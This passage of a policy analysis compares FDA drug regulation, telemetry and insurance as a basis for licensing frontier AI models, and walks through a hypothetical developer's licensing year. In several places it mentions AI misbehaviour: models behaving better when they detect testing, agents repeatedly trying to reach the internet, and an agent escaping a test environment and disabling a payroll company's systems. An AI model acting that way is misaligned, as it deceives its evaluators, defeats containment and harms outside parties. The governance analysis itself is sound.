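Most applications succeed. According to preliminary data in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones from the 2024 fiscal year in the first round of review. For the previous year's applications, it had reported 77% and 56%. A company that gets a refusal can fix the problem and apply again. Most bad drugs drop out during the trials, so the high approval rate doesn't show that the FDA is lenient. AI developers could likewise abandon or repair dangerous models before applying for approval, so a regulator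 that rarely refused anyone might still be effective.

Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reports a median of 11.7 months from submission to approval for novel products in 2024. Salvador cites a median of 32.5 months for 1980. A new voucher programme is meant to cut some reviews to one or two months, but its first approval only brought an existing antibiotic back to the market.

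Companies pay for much of this work. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* sets the fiscal year 2027 fee at $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data, plus $416,857 a year for each product on sale. A small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application. If 57 AI models a year each paid the full application fee, the regulator would collect about $262 million, seven times the cost of paying the 75 reviewers in the earlier estimate $500,000 each.

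The drawback is that the FDA depends on the industry's money. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance targets with industry representatives before each renewal. A legislature could reduce this pressure by making AI fees permanent and keeping review deadlines out of negotiations with industry.

### Conditions, reports and the Sentinel network

The FDA can attach conditions to an approval. The label sets out the approved uses, doses and warnings, and the company may have to do further studies after the drug goes on sale.

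The FDA can also restrict distribution of the most dangerous drugs. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors may prescribe it, patients get at most four weeks' supply at a time, and women who could become pregnant need regular pregnancy tests. Those controls made it reasonable to allow a drug that Kelsey had rightly kept off the US market. A licence for an AI model could similarly limit access to the model's strongest hacking abilities to security firms that the regulator had checked.

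Once a drug is on sale, the company must report any serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days. During trials, the limit is seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. The company sends the FDA less urgent reports on a new drug every quarter for three years and then every year. California's usual deadline for AI incidents is also 15 days, but a drug company has to report a reaction to a drug on the market even if it doesn't believe the drug caused it.

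Doctors and patients can report reactions too, but they usually don't. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

Partly for this reason, Congress told the FDA in 2007 to build a system that looks for harm without waiting for reports. That system, Sentinel, uses the insurance and medical records of more than 100 million people. The records stay with the insurers and hospitals. The FDA sends them all the same program, which might count heart attacks among people taking each of two drugs, and they send back the totals. AI developers could answer a regulator's questions in this way without handing over users' conversations. But a difference in the totals is weaker evidence than a trial, because the people who take one drug may be sicker to begin with than those who take the other.

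### What the trials of Vioxx missed

The drug company Merck designed the painkiller Vioxx to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, many for only a few weeks or months, and the results showed no increase in heart attacks.

Trials of this size can easily miss a rare danger. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Among 20 million users, roughly the number of Americans who took Vioxx, that rate would mean 20,000 cases.

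Heart attacks posed a different problem because they are common, so a doctor whose 65-year-old patient has one would not normally suspect a painkiller. Researchers can only detect the extra heart attacks by comparing a large group of users with similar people who don't take the drug. Incident reports on AI have the same limitation. They can reveal a strange event, such as an agent breaking into another company, but not a small rise in ordinary fraud.

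The first warning came from a Merck trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. Those on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, but 0.4% had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, but the trial could not settle the question because no group took a placebo. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000, and its editors later said the article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group.

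FDA advisers discussed the results in February 2001, but the label did not include the new heart data until April 2002. The FDA had no power to dictate the wording, so it had to negotiate with Merck.

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. This time the comparison group took a placebo. Of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. That came to 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years (one patient-year is one person taking part for a year). The difference is

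1.50 − 0.78 = 0.72 per 100 patient-years

or one extra event for every 139 people who took Vioxx for a year.

Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, more than five years after its approval and almost four years after the VIGOR article. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

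Vioxx sales reached about $2.5 billion in 2003. At that rate, Merck took in around $9.6 billion between the VIGOR article and the withdrawal. It agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, and in 2011 to pay $950 million to settle charges and claims over its marketing. Together, these payments came to only about 60% of the estimated sales, though Merck's profit on Vioxx was smaller than its sales, and its shares also fell by more than a quarter on the day of the withdrawal.

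In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and require studies of drugs already on sale. Taking a drug off the market is still slow if the company resists. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature births, in 2011 on limited evidence. A larger trial found in 2019 that it didn't work. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in October 2020 but did not issue a final decision until April 2023. The government can immediately suspend a drug that poses an imminent hazard, but has used that power only once, in 1977. An AI regulator that relied on careful approval could face the same delays if it had only a slow way to withdraw that approval.

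### Paying for injuries from trials and vaccines

EU law requires every member state to have a system for compensating people injured in clinical trials, through insurance, a guarantee or something equivalent. The company running the trial must use it, and the cover must suit the risk. Germany requires insurance of at least €500,000 for each death or permanent disability, and the insurer has to pay even if nobody was at fault. American federal law doesn't require any such cover, only that researchers tell volunteers in riskier trials whether compensation is available.

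A 2006 drug trial in London showed why both the amount of insurance and its start date matter. Six healthy men became critically ill within hours of taking a new drug from TeGenero, a small German company. TeGenero reportedly had £2 million of insurance, and it was insolvent within months. The drug had never been on sale, so compulsory insurance that started with the first sale would not have covered the men. An AI developer can also injure outsiders while a model is still in testing, as the breaches of 2026 showed, so an insurance requirement should start before release.

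The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows what can happen when insurers refuse to provide cover. After a soldier died of a new flu strain, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. Insurers would not cover the manufacturers, partly because they feared the cost of defending thousands of lawsuits, including weak ones. The manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without cover. In August Congress passed a law requiring people injured by the vaccine to claim against the federal government, which could then recover money from any negligent manufacturer.

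Vaccination began in October and stopped in December, after some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. About 45 million people received the vaccine, and it caused the syndrome in roughly one in 100,000 of them, or around 450 people. The epidemic never came, but the government received about 4,000 claims and paid out around $90 million, or $2 per vaccinated person.

A charge of $2 a dose could have covered those claims, but nobody knew that in advance. The government also had little bargaining power because it wanted the vaccine quickly. It would be in a similar position if it urgently needed a frontier model for defence and the developer refused to supply it without protection from lawsuits.

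Congress later set up a different system for childhood vaccines. Each dose is taxed 75 cents for every disease it prevents. The money goes into a fund, and people with recognised injuries can claim from it without proving fault. This works because doctors can list the injuries that each vaccine is known to cause, which nobody could yet do for a frontier model.

### The argument over an FDA for AI

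Two studies in August 2024 examined whether FDA-style approval would suit frontier AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, doubt that a regulator could easily define the product. They also point out that no one can assign a probability to some harms, that harm could spread beyond the user, and that many companies may share the work of building and running one system. But they expect an approval requirement to make companies test more, because a regulator would probably demand stronger evidence than the companies would demand of themselves. They think better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of the problems.

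Salvador is more hopeful, although he bases his plan mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above 10^26 operations. It would have to describe its security measures and predict how the model's abilities would develop. Testing the partly trained model against these predictions would show whether its progress was still manageable. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would check the results before setting the conditions of release.

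He admits nobody can yet write a complete list of requirements or design reliable experiments for all of them. He also worries about secret internal use, the downsides of delay, and a compute threshold becoming outdated. He cites a forecast that training a model with the abilities expected at 10^26 operations, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028. Far more developers could then need permission.

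Two of his arguments now look weaker. Like Belfield, he expected only a few projects a year. He also cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, but in January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA also relied on Boeing for much of the safety work when it certified the 737 MAX, before two crashes abroad killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator would similarly depend on developers' own experiments.

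The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) likewise argues that the need for approval motivates companies better than fines do. It adds that the FDA's demands produced much of what the public knows about how drugs work. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *lessons from the fda for ai* objected that the institute had ignored the FDA's "enormous harms to economic productivity and innovation".

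Some evidence supports this objection. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, although defenders of the law say the decline had begun earlier. American patients also waited years for some drugs that Europeans already had. That delay has mostly disappeared, and the FDA says 70% of the novel drugs it approved in 2025 were available in the United States first.

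Officials may still be too cautious, because the public notices deaths caused by an approved drug but rarely notices deaths that a delayed drug would have prevented. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* quotes two critics of the FDA, who wrote in 2007 that "a fearful regulator" demands unnecessary tests to protect himself. An AI regulator would probably feel the same pressure.

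The idea attracted new support in 2026. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reports that Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs and wanted an agency modelled on the FAA. The following month, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded standards body. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that under the plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass before developers could offer them in the United States.

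Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reports that in October the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval of AI. Hinton said that proving a drug safe can cost about $1 billion and that AI should face at least as much scrutiny. In Sky News Arabia's *An "FDA" for AI: Is the Idea Workable?*, the analyst Alan Al-Qareh replies that only the largest companies could afford this, and that a drug takes ten years to reach patients while a model is out of date in six months. He would instead make developers buy insurance from independent insurers that assess their safety, though such cover is still scarce.

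His point about speed is fair, but testing a model takes much less time than running clinical trials. A 30-day review would also take only a sixth of a model's six months, whereas the FDA's median of 11.7 months would be longer than that whole period.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers FDA-style approval "deeply flawed", but thinks the White House's informal control of releases in June 2026 was in some ways worse. The FDA at least makes technical decisions under a law passed by Congress, and a company can appeal.

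### Where a model differs from a drug

A drug's chemical formula is fixed, but a developer can change an AI model after release with further training, new instructions or new tools. The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices that contain AI. Since 2022 it has had explicit power to approve a device together with a plan that limits later changes and sets out how the company will test them. A frontier licence could include a similar plan for routine updates. The standards would also need updating, and Mark and Scher worry that the normal procedure for writing federal rules is too slow for AI.

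The FDA judges a drug for a particular disease, so it can compare lives saved with side effects. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, but the original trials provide little evidence about those uses. Nearly every use of a general-purpose model would likewise fall outside what a regulator had tested. The regulator could test for a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but it could not show that a model was safe for everything people might do with it.

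Drug trials also rely on a drug acting the same way in a trial as it does afterwards, whereas a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A trial with 50 volunteers limits the damage from a bad drug because the drug mostly injures the people who take it. But one user of a model, or one escaped agent, could harm people who never agreed to take part.

A drug in a locked laboratory endangers very few people, so the FDA first requires permission just before anyone takes it. A frontier model can do damage as soon as it has access to other computers, which may be months before its release. An AI regulator that followed the FDA's logic would therefore require a check before internal deployment and another each time the developer wanted to give the model to more people or connect it to more systems.

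## How licence, telemetry and insurance would work together

Checks before internal deployment and before each wider release would give a regulator several chances to refuse permission. Between checks, the regulator would need telemetry to learn whether the developer was keeping to the licence conditions. If a check missed something and people were harmed, their compensation would depend on the developer's money and insurance. A law combining licensing, telemetry and insurance would need four links between them.

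| Link | Legal duty | Who holds the data | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry checks the licence conditions | Developer must record certain events and send alerts | Developer keeps the logs, regulator gets alerts and totals, data centre operator keeps its own chip and power records | Missing data count as a breach, and the regulator can inspect or pause the activity |
| Proof of insurance keeps the licence valid | Developer must hold a set amount of cover, and the insurer must warn the regulator before ending it | Insurer has the policy, regulator has a certificate | No new training or releases until the developer replaces the cover |
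| The insurer uses the same data to set its price and terms | Developer must give the insurer access, and the insurer must report serious faults to the regulator | Insurer reads the logs at the developer's site | Premium rises, or the insurer gives notice that it will end cover |
| Insurance pays when an approval proves mistaken | Developer stays liable for an approved model and must preserve its logs | Developer, with a second copy that its staff and models can't alter | Developer's reserve pays next, and victims or taxpayers bear the rest |

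The regulator would use telemetry to check whether a developer is complying with its licence, while the insurer would use it to estimate risk. Suppose the agents in a developer's tests try to reach the internet 40 times in three months and fail every time. The developer has kept its tests isolated, as its licence requires, so the regulator has no breach to punish. The insurer could still raise the premium, because a later attempt might succeed.

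A legislature could easily break the fourth link by accident. If it protects developers of approved models from claims, their liability insurance pays nothing when an approval turns out to be wrong. For insurance to cover regulators' mistakes, a licence can't be a complete defence in court.

### One developer's year

Suppose Congress has passed a law with all four links, and a developer with 100,000 chips wants to train a new model. The law licenses companies for a calendar year and requires approval for each training run above 10^26 FLOP. Developers must also prove that they can pay $2 billion in damages. This developer has a $500 million insurance policy, which costs $40 million a year, and $1.5 billion in a protected reserve. The emergency order deadlines below come from the FRONTIER Act, and the other figures are illustrative.

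**Application.** On January 4 the developer files its safety case, its security plan, the insurer's certificate and the planned size of the run, 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The regulator has 60 days to decide. Its inspectors visit the developer, and its staff confirm that the insurance policy and the reserve exist. On March 3 it grants the licence and approves the run, on condition that every isolated test has an alarm that alerts both the developer and the regulator if a model reaches the internet.

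The approved training run starts on March 10. At the speed assumed earlier for such a site, it will reach its limit after 58 days, on May 7. The developer reports its running total every day, and the data centre operator separately reports chip-hours and power use. The regulator must question any mismatch within two days.

**Reported overrun.** The licence requires the developer to warn the regulator at 90% of the compute limit if it expects to exceed that limit. On May 1 the developer asks for another 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 12 more days of training. Without approval, the run must pause when it reaches the limit in six days. The regulator checks the developer's total against the operator's records, finds that they match, and approves the extension on May 6 on the condition that the developer tests the model before using it internally. If the regulator took 60 days to decide, the chips would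 sit idle for almost two months, so the law needs a faster procedure for licence changes than for new applications.

**Insurer's audit.** The developer must tell its insurer about the extension within two days. The insurer sends auditors on June 1, and after two weeks of reading logs they find that one test environment has no alarm. The insurer must report this to the regulator within five days, and it gives the developer until July 15 to install the alarm or pay an extra $10 million. On July 10 the developer says it has installed the alarm, but nobody checks.

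**Serious incident.** On August 10 an agent escapes that environment and disables a payroll company's systems. The new alarm goes off, but staff had connected it only to the developer's control room, where nobody reads the alert for nine hours. The developer then stops the test and tells the regulator and the payroll company the same day, within the law's 24-hour limit. A staged breach in July would have revealed the faulty connection.

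On August 11, after reading the developer's notice and logs, the regulator issues a provisional emergency order suspending all use of the new model. The developer's older models stay on sale, so hospitals and other customers can keep using them. The order will lapse after 45 days, on September 25, unless the regulator replaces it with a final one.

**Appeal.** The developer has ten days to request a hearing and does so on August 14. The regulator then has until September 13 to show that it has adequate evidence and to rule. The developer argues that one badly connected alarm doesn't justify stopping everything. On September 12 the regulator partly agrees. Its final order allows internal use without internet access, but forbids tests of agents until outside evaluators have tried every alarm. The developer could now go to court, but it fixes the alarms instead because that is quicker, and the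 regulator lifts the order on October 9.

**Renewal.** The developer applies on November 1 for the next year's licence, and the regulator has until December 31 to decide. By then the payroll company and its clients have proved $120 million in losses. The developer has paid the first $20 million and the insurer the other $100 million, which leaves $400 million of cover. The developer must restore the $100 million within 30 days or add that sum to its reserve. The insurer offers a new policy for $50 million, on condition that someone tests the alarms every quarter. The regulator reviews the year's telemetry and the insurer's audit, then renews the licence with a similar condition.

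Very little of this could happen under existing law. The table shows the closest powers that legislatures had enacted by early December 2026.

| Step | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Application | No approval; developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will | No approval; disclosure statements in New York and Illinois from 2027 |
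| Proof of insurance | None | None |
| Training run and overrun | Commission can demand information but has no approval power | None |
| Insurer's audit | None; the AI Office can evaluate a model itself | None; Illinois requires a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Serious incident | Report "without undue delay" | California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but a break-in like this one might not count |
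| Emergency suspension | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall and fine a refusal, though perhaps not for a model in internal use only | No power in an AI statute; export controls had a similar effect in June |
| Appeal | EU courts | Depends on the power used; courts have little scope to review export controls |
| Renewal | None | Developers renew disclosure statements, which officials can't reject because a model is dangerous |

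### Shavell's four tests

A licence prevents harm by controlling what a company does, whereas liability makes the company pay afterwards. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proposed four tests for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

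Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know more than officials, because companies can choose the best precautions themselves. This is largely true of frontier AI, where, according to Trout, the industry has virtually all the relevant expertise. But governments know more about some dangers, such as how a terrorist group might try to make a biological weapon. A regulator that received telemetry from every developer could also notice patterns that no single company would see.

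A developer with $100 billion in assets has a strong reason to prevent a $20 billion accident, because it would have to pay all the damages. The developer and its insurer could not cover a $1 trillion loss, so regulation has to be the main safeguard against one.

Developers may also escape lawsuits because nobody traces the harm to them. Suppose a model's break-ins cause $100 million of damage, but the victims have only a one in four chance of identifying the developer. The developer then expects to pay $25 million. If compulsory logs raise the chance to three in four, it expects to pay $75 million, which triples its financial incentive to prevent the break-ins.

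Logs can't help with every kind of harm. Trout gives the example of the decline of American newsrooms, which had several causes and involved many companies, so nobody would know whom to sue. If AI caused a gradual loss of this kind, only regulation could address it, if anything could.

Both systems are expensive to run. The costs of liability include lawyers, courts and the time of the people involved, as Shavell notes elsewhere. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reports that about half of the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine compensation programme.

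The team of 75 reviewers estimated earlier would cost $37.5 million a year at $500,000 each. If half of all awards go on legal and other costs, liability would cost the same once courts award $75 million a year. This comparison leaves out what developers spend on complying with a licence, which could be far more than the reviewers' pay. Liability is probably cheaper when accidents are rare, because most of its costs arise only after someone gets hurt.

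Under these tests, liability is better suited to losses that a developer could pay for and victims could trace, and regulation to catastrophes, even though officials know less than developers. Shavell similarly thought the law should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) argues that using regulation and liability together is generally better than relying on one, because each can partly make up for the other's weakness. Regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because some companies can't pay damages or are never sued. The model doesn't settle how much of each a country needs, and frontier AI adds the problem that even the developer may not know the risk.

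### A licence without insurance

*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes an independent regulator that would enforce common safety rules through licences, fines, compulsory reports and audits. The rules would automatically cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The regulator could add models between 10^24 and 10^26 case by case, for instance if they showed signs of planning or modifying themselves. This would cover some of the efficient models that a fixed threshold misses, but developers just below 10^26 would not know in advance whether the rules applied to them.

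Ayobami would also replace each company's own definition of danger with four official risk levels. Under the companies' present frameworks, one company might consider a model too dangerous to release while another considered a similar model safe. If a model reached the third level, meaning it could do the work of a junior AI researcher, the developer could not release it without adequate safeguards. If it reached the fourth, meaning it could automate all of AI research, the developer would have to stop developing it until safeguards existed.

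The main advantage of a licence alone is that it doesn't depend on an insurance market that barely exists. It also deals directly with harm that money can't repair. But if a regulator approved a model by mistake, victims could claim only what the developer had left, and a developer that met the official standard would gain little by exceeding it. Ayobami accepts that developers are currently better placed than regulators to evaluate their models, so mistaken approvals are likely.

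### Private oversight in place of a licence

Other proposals would leave most of the supervision to private organisations. Trout prefers insurers for this role because insurance is a mature industry that governments already know how to regulate. He thinks other market-based schemes needlessly try to recreate what insurance already provides. Two of the best known use private regulators instead.

Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies rather than models, wants a government commission to license several private bodies. Developers could choose to join one, follow its safety standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, they would be immune from injury claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

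He argues for immunity by comparing AI with other basic technologies. A phone company doesn't have to compensate the victims of a fraudster who uses its network, and he thinks it would be just as unreasonable to make an AI developer pay for everything people do with machine intelligence. He also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money. For example, a Chinese start-up built an agent called Manus partly on an Anthropic model. If Manus had caused harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit, however little it had contributed.

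The comparison is limited because an AI developer can test whether its model could help design a weapon and refuse such requests, which a phone company can't do with its network. Ball leaves developers liable if a model escapes during internal use, so his immunity would not have covered the Hugging Face breach. But it would cover many disasters that criminals caused using a model, and insurers would then have little reason to prevent them. As a possible compromise, he suggests limiting full immunity to property damage below, say, $500 million. Above that, a court could presume that the developer had been careful unless the victims proved otherwise, or the developer could lose its immunity completely.

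Competition between private bodies could encourage them to be lenient. Ball argues that careful companies would avoid a lax body because, if the commission revoked its licence for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose immunity. But this threat is weak if most of the industry uses the same body, because officials would hesitate to expose all those companies to lawsuits at once.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes requiring AI developers to hire a private regulator. The government would set the result it wanted and license competing regulators to achieve it. Developers could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but the government could suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the required result. Hadfield and Clark published an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, in 2020. Clark is a co-founder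 of Anthropic.

Hadfield and Clark describe how this might work for biological weapons. An expert group in government would license companies that test models. The tests would have to give high confidence that a model doesn't help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The group would judge each company's methods and replace this general principle with more specific requirements as it learned. Hadfield and Clark argue that even if government could hire top engineers, those engineers would lack the incentives and support to invent good tests. Companies that test their own models answer to their managers instead of the public. A market for testing would attract investment in better tests and leave elected governments to decide what the tests should achieve.

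The scheme should work best where results are easy to measure. A government can compare accident rates for self-driving cars, another of the proposal's examples, but it can't wait for AI catastrophes to find out which private regulator is lax. Suppose one private regulator oversees two developers for ten years. If each developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is a 98% chance that none occurs. If lax oversight raises each developer's yearly chance to 1%, the chance that none occurs is still 82%. The expert group would therefore have to judge the private regulators' tests, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

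### A licence with insurance

The opinion piece in Common Dreams proposes a federal licence that requires insurance. It also proposes making executives personally liable if they carelessly certify a model as safe, and forbidding insurers from covering that liability. This would reduce moral hazard, because the executives would keep some of the risk.

Contracts for computing power are a particular concern because a developer may have to keep paying during a suspension. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, and about 80% of that is non-cancellable. If the payments are spread evenly, Anthropic owes about $41 billion a year, or $5 billion during a 45-day suspension. The company could use some of the computers for other work, but it would still have a strong reason to fight a suspension. A licensing law could require future contracts to let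 developers delay payments during an official suspension, although suppliers would probably charge more for accepting that risk.

Shavell's tests support Weil's plan to leave insurers the losses they could pay for and have the government supervise the more extreme risks. But the plan requires the government to develop its own expertise, and a combined system makes it easier for one institution to wrongly assume that another has done its job.

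### How the links could fail

**An insurer could decide who may operate.** If cover is a condition of the licence, a developer that no insurer accepts cannot operate, even though no official has ruled against it. The danger is greatest with a single insurer, which Trout prefers. If that insurer were a mutual, the rejected developer's competitors would own it. The law could require the insurer to give written reasons within 14 days and let the developer appeal to the regulator, which could order the insurer to offer cover if the refusal had no safety justification. The regulator should rarely do so, because an insurer that has to accept everyone loses its main way of disciplining careless customers.

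**Companies could keep worse records.** A developer that expects victims' lawyers to read its logs has a reason to record less, or to have its own lawyers run every investigation to keep the results confidential. Insurance can make this worse if a company that reports near misses pays higher premiums than one that hides them. An insurer could reduce the problem by raising premiums for faults it discovers itself, but not for those the developer reports promptly.

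Under American aviation law, people suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's official report on a crash as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. An AI law could make a similar compromise by keeping a developer's own analysis of an incident out of court while giving victims access to the logs. If logs that the licence required were missing, the court could assume they would have supported the victims' case.

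The regulator could rely too much on the insurer. An insurer that can lose at most $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $500 million or $1 trillion. It has little financial reason to pay for precautions that only reduce damage beyond $500 million. An understaffed regulator might still accept the insurer's audit as proof that the developer is safe.

Separate checks are also more likely to find a fault. Suppose the regulator and the insurer would each miss a serious fault 20% of the time. If their checks are independent, both would miss it only 4% of the time. If the regulator just reads the insurer's report, the figure rises back to 20%. The same happens if the insurer assumes a licensed developer is safe. The regulator should therefore repeat a sample of the insurer's checks and do its own work on catastrophic risks.

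Trout worries that successful private supervision could discourage governments from building their own expertise. He says it can also lead to better public rules, as when insurers lobbied for laws requiring airbags in cars. Better rules are more likely if insurers must share what they learn with the regulator.

**A lapse in insurance could stop safety work.** If a licence ends as soon as the insurance does, a developer might have to switch off the models it uses to monitor other models, or stop investigating an incident. OpenAI's search for past breaches used around 7,000 chips, and a complete ban on operating models could have interrupted it. An insurer should therefore have to notify the regulator before it ends a policy, as insurers of American trucking companies already do. Sixty days' notice would give the developer time to find another insurer.

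If it couldn't find one, the regulator could forbid new training and releases but allow safety tests, repairs and essential services. The developer's reserve would be available to pay for any harm. A developer might then describe ordinary research as safety work. The regulator could limit this by approving a list of tasks and capping the number of chips, which telemetry could check. With 5,000 of its 100,000 chips, the developer in the example would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 FLOP, so it could do a lot of testing but not quickly train another frontier model.
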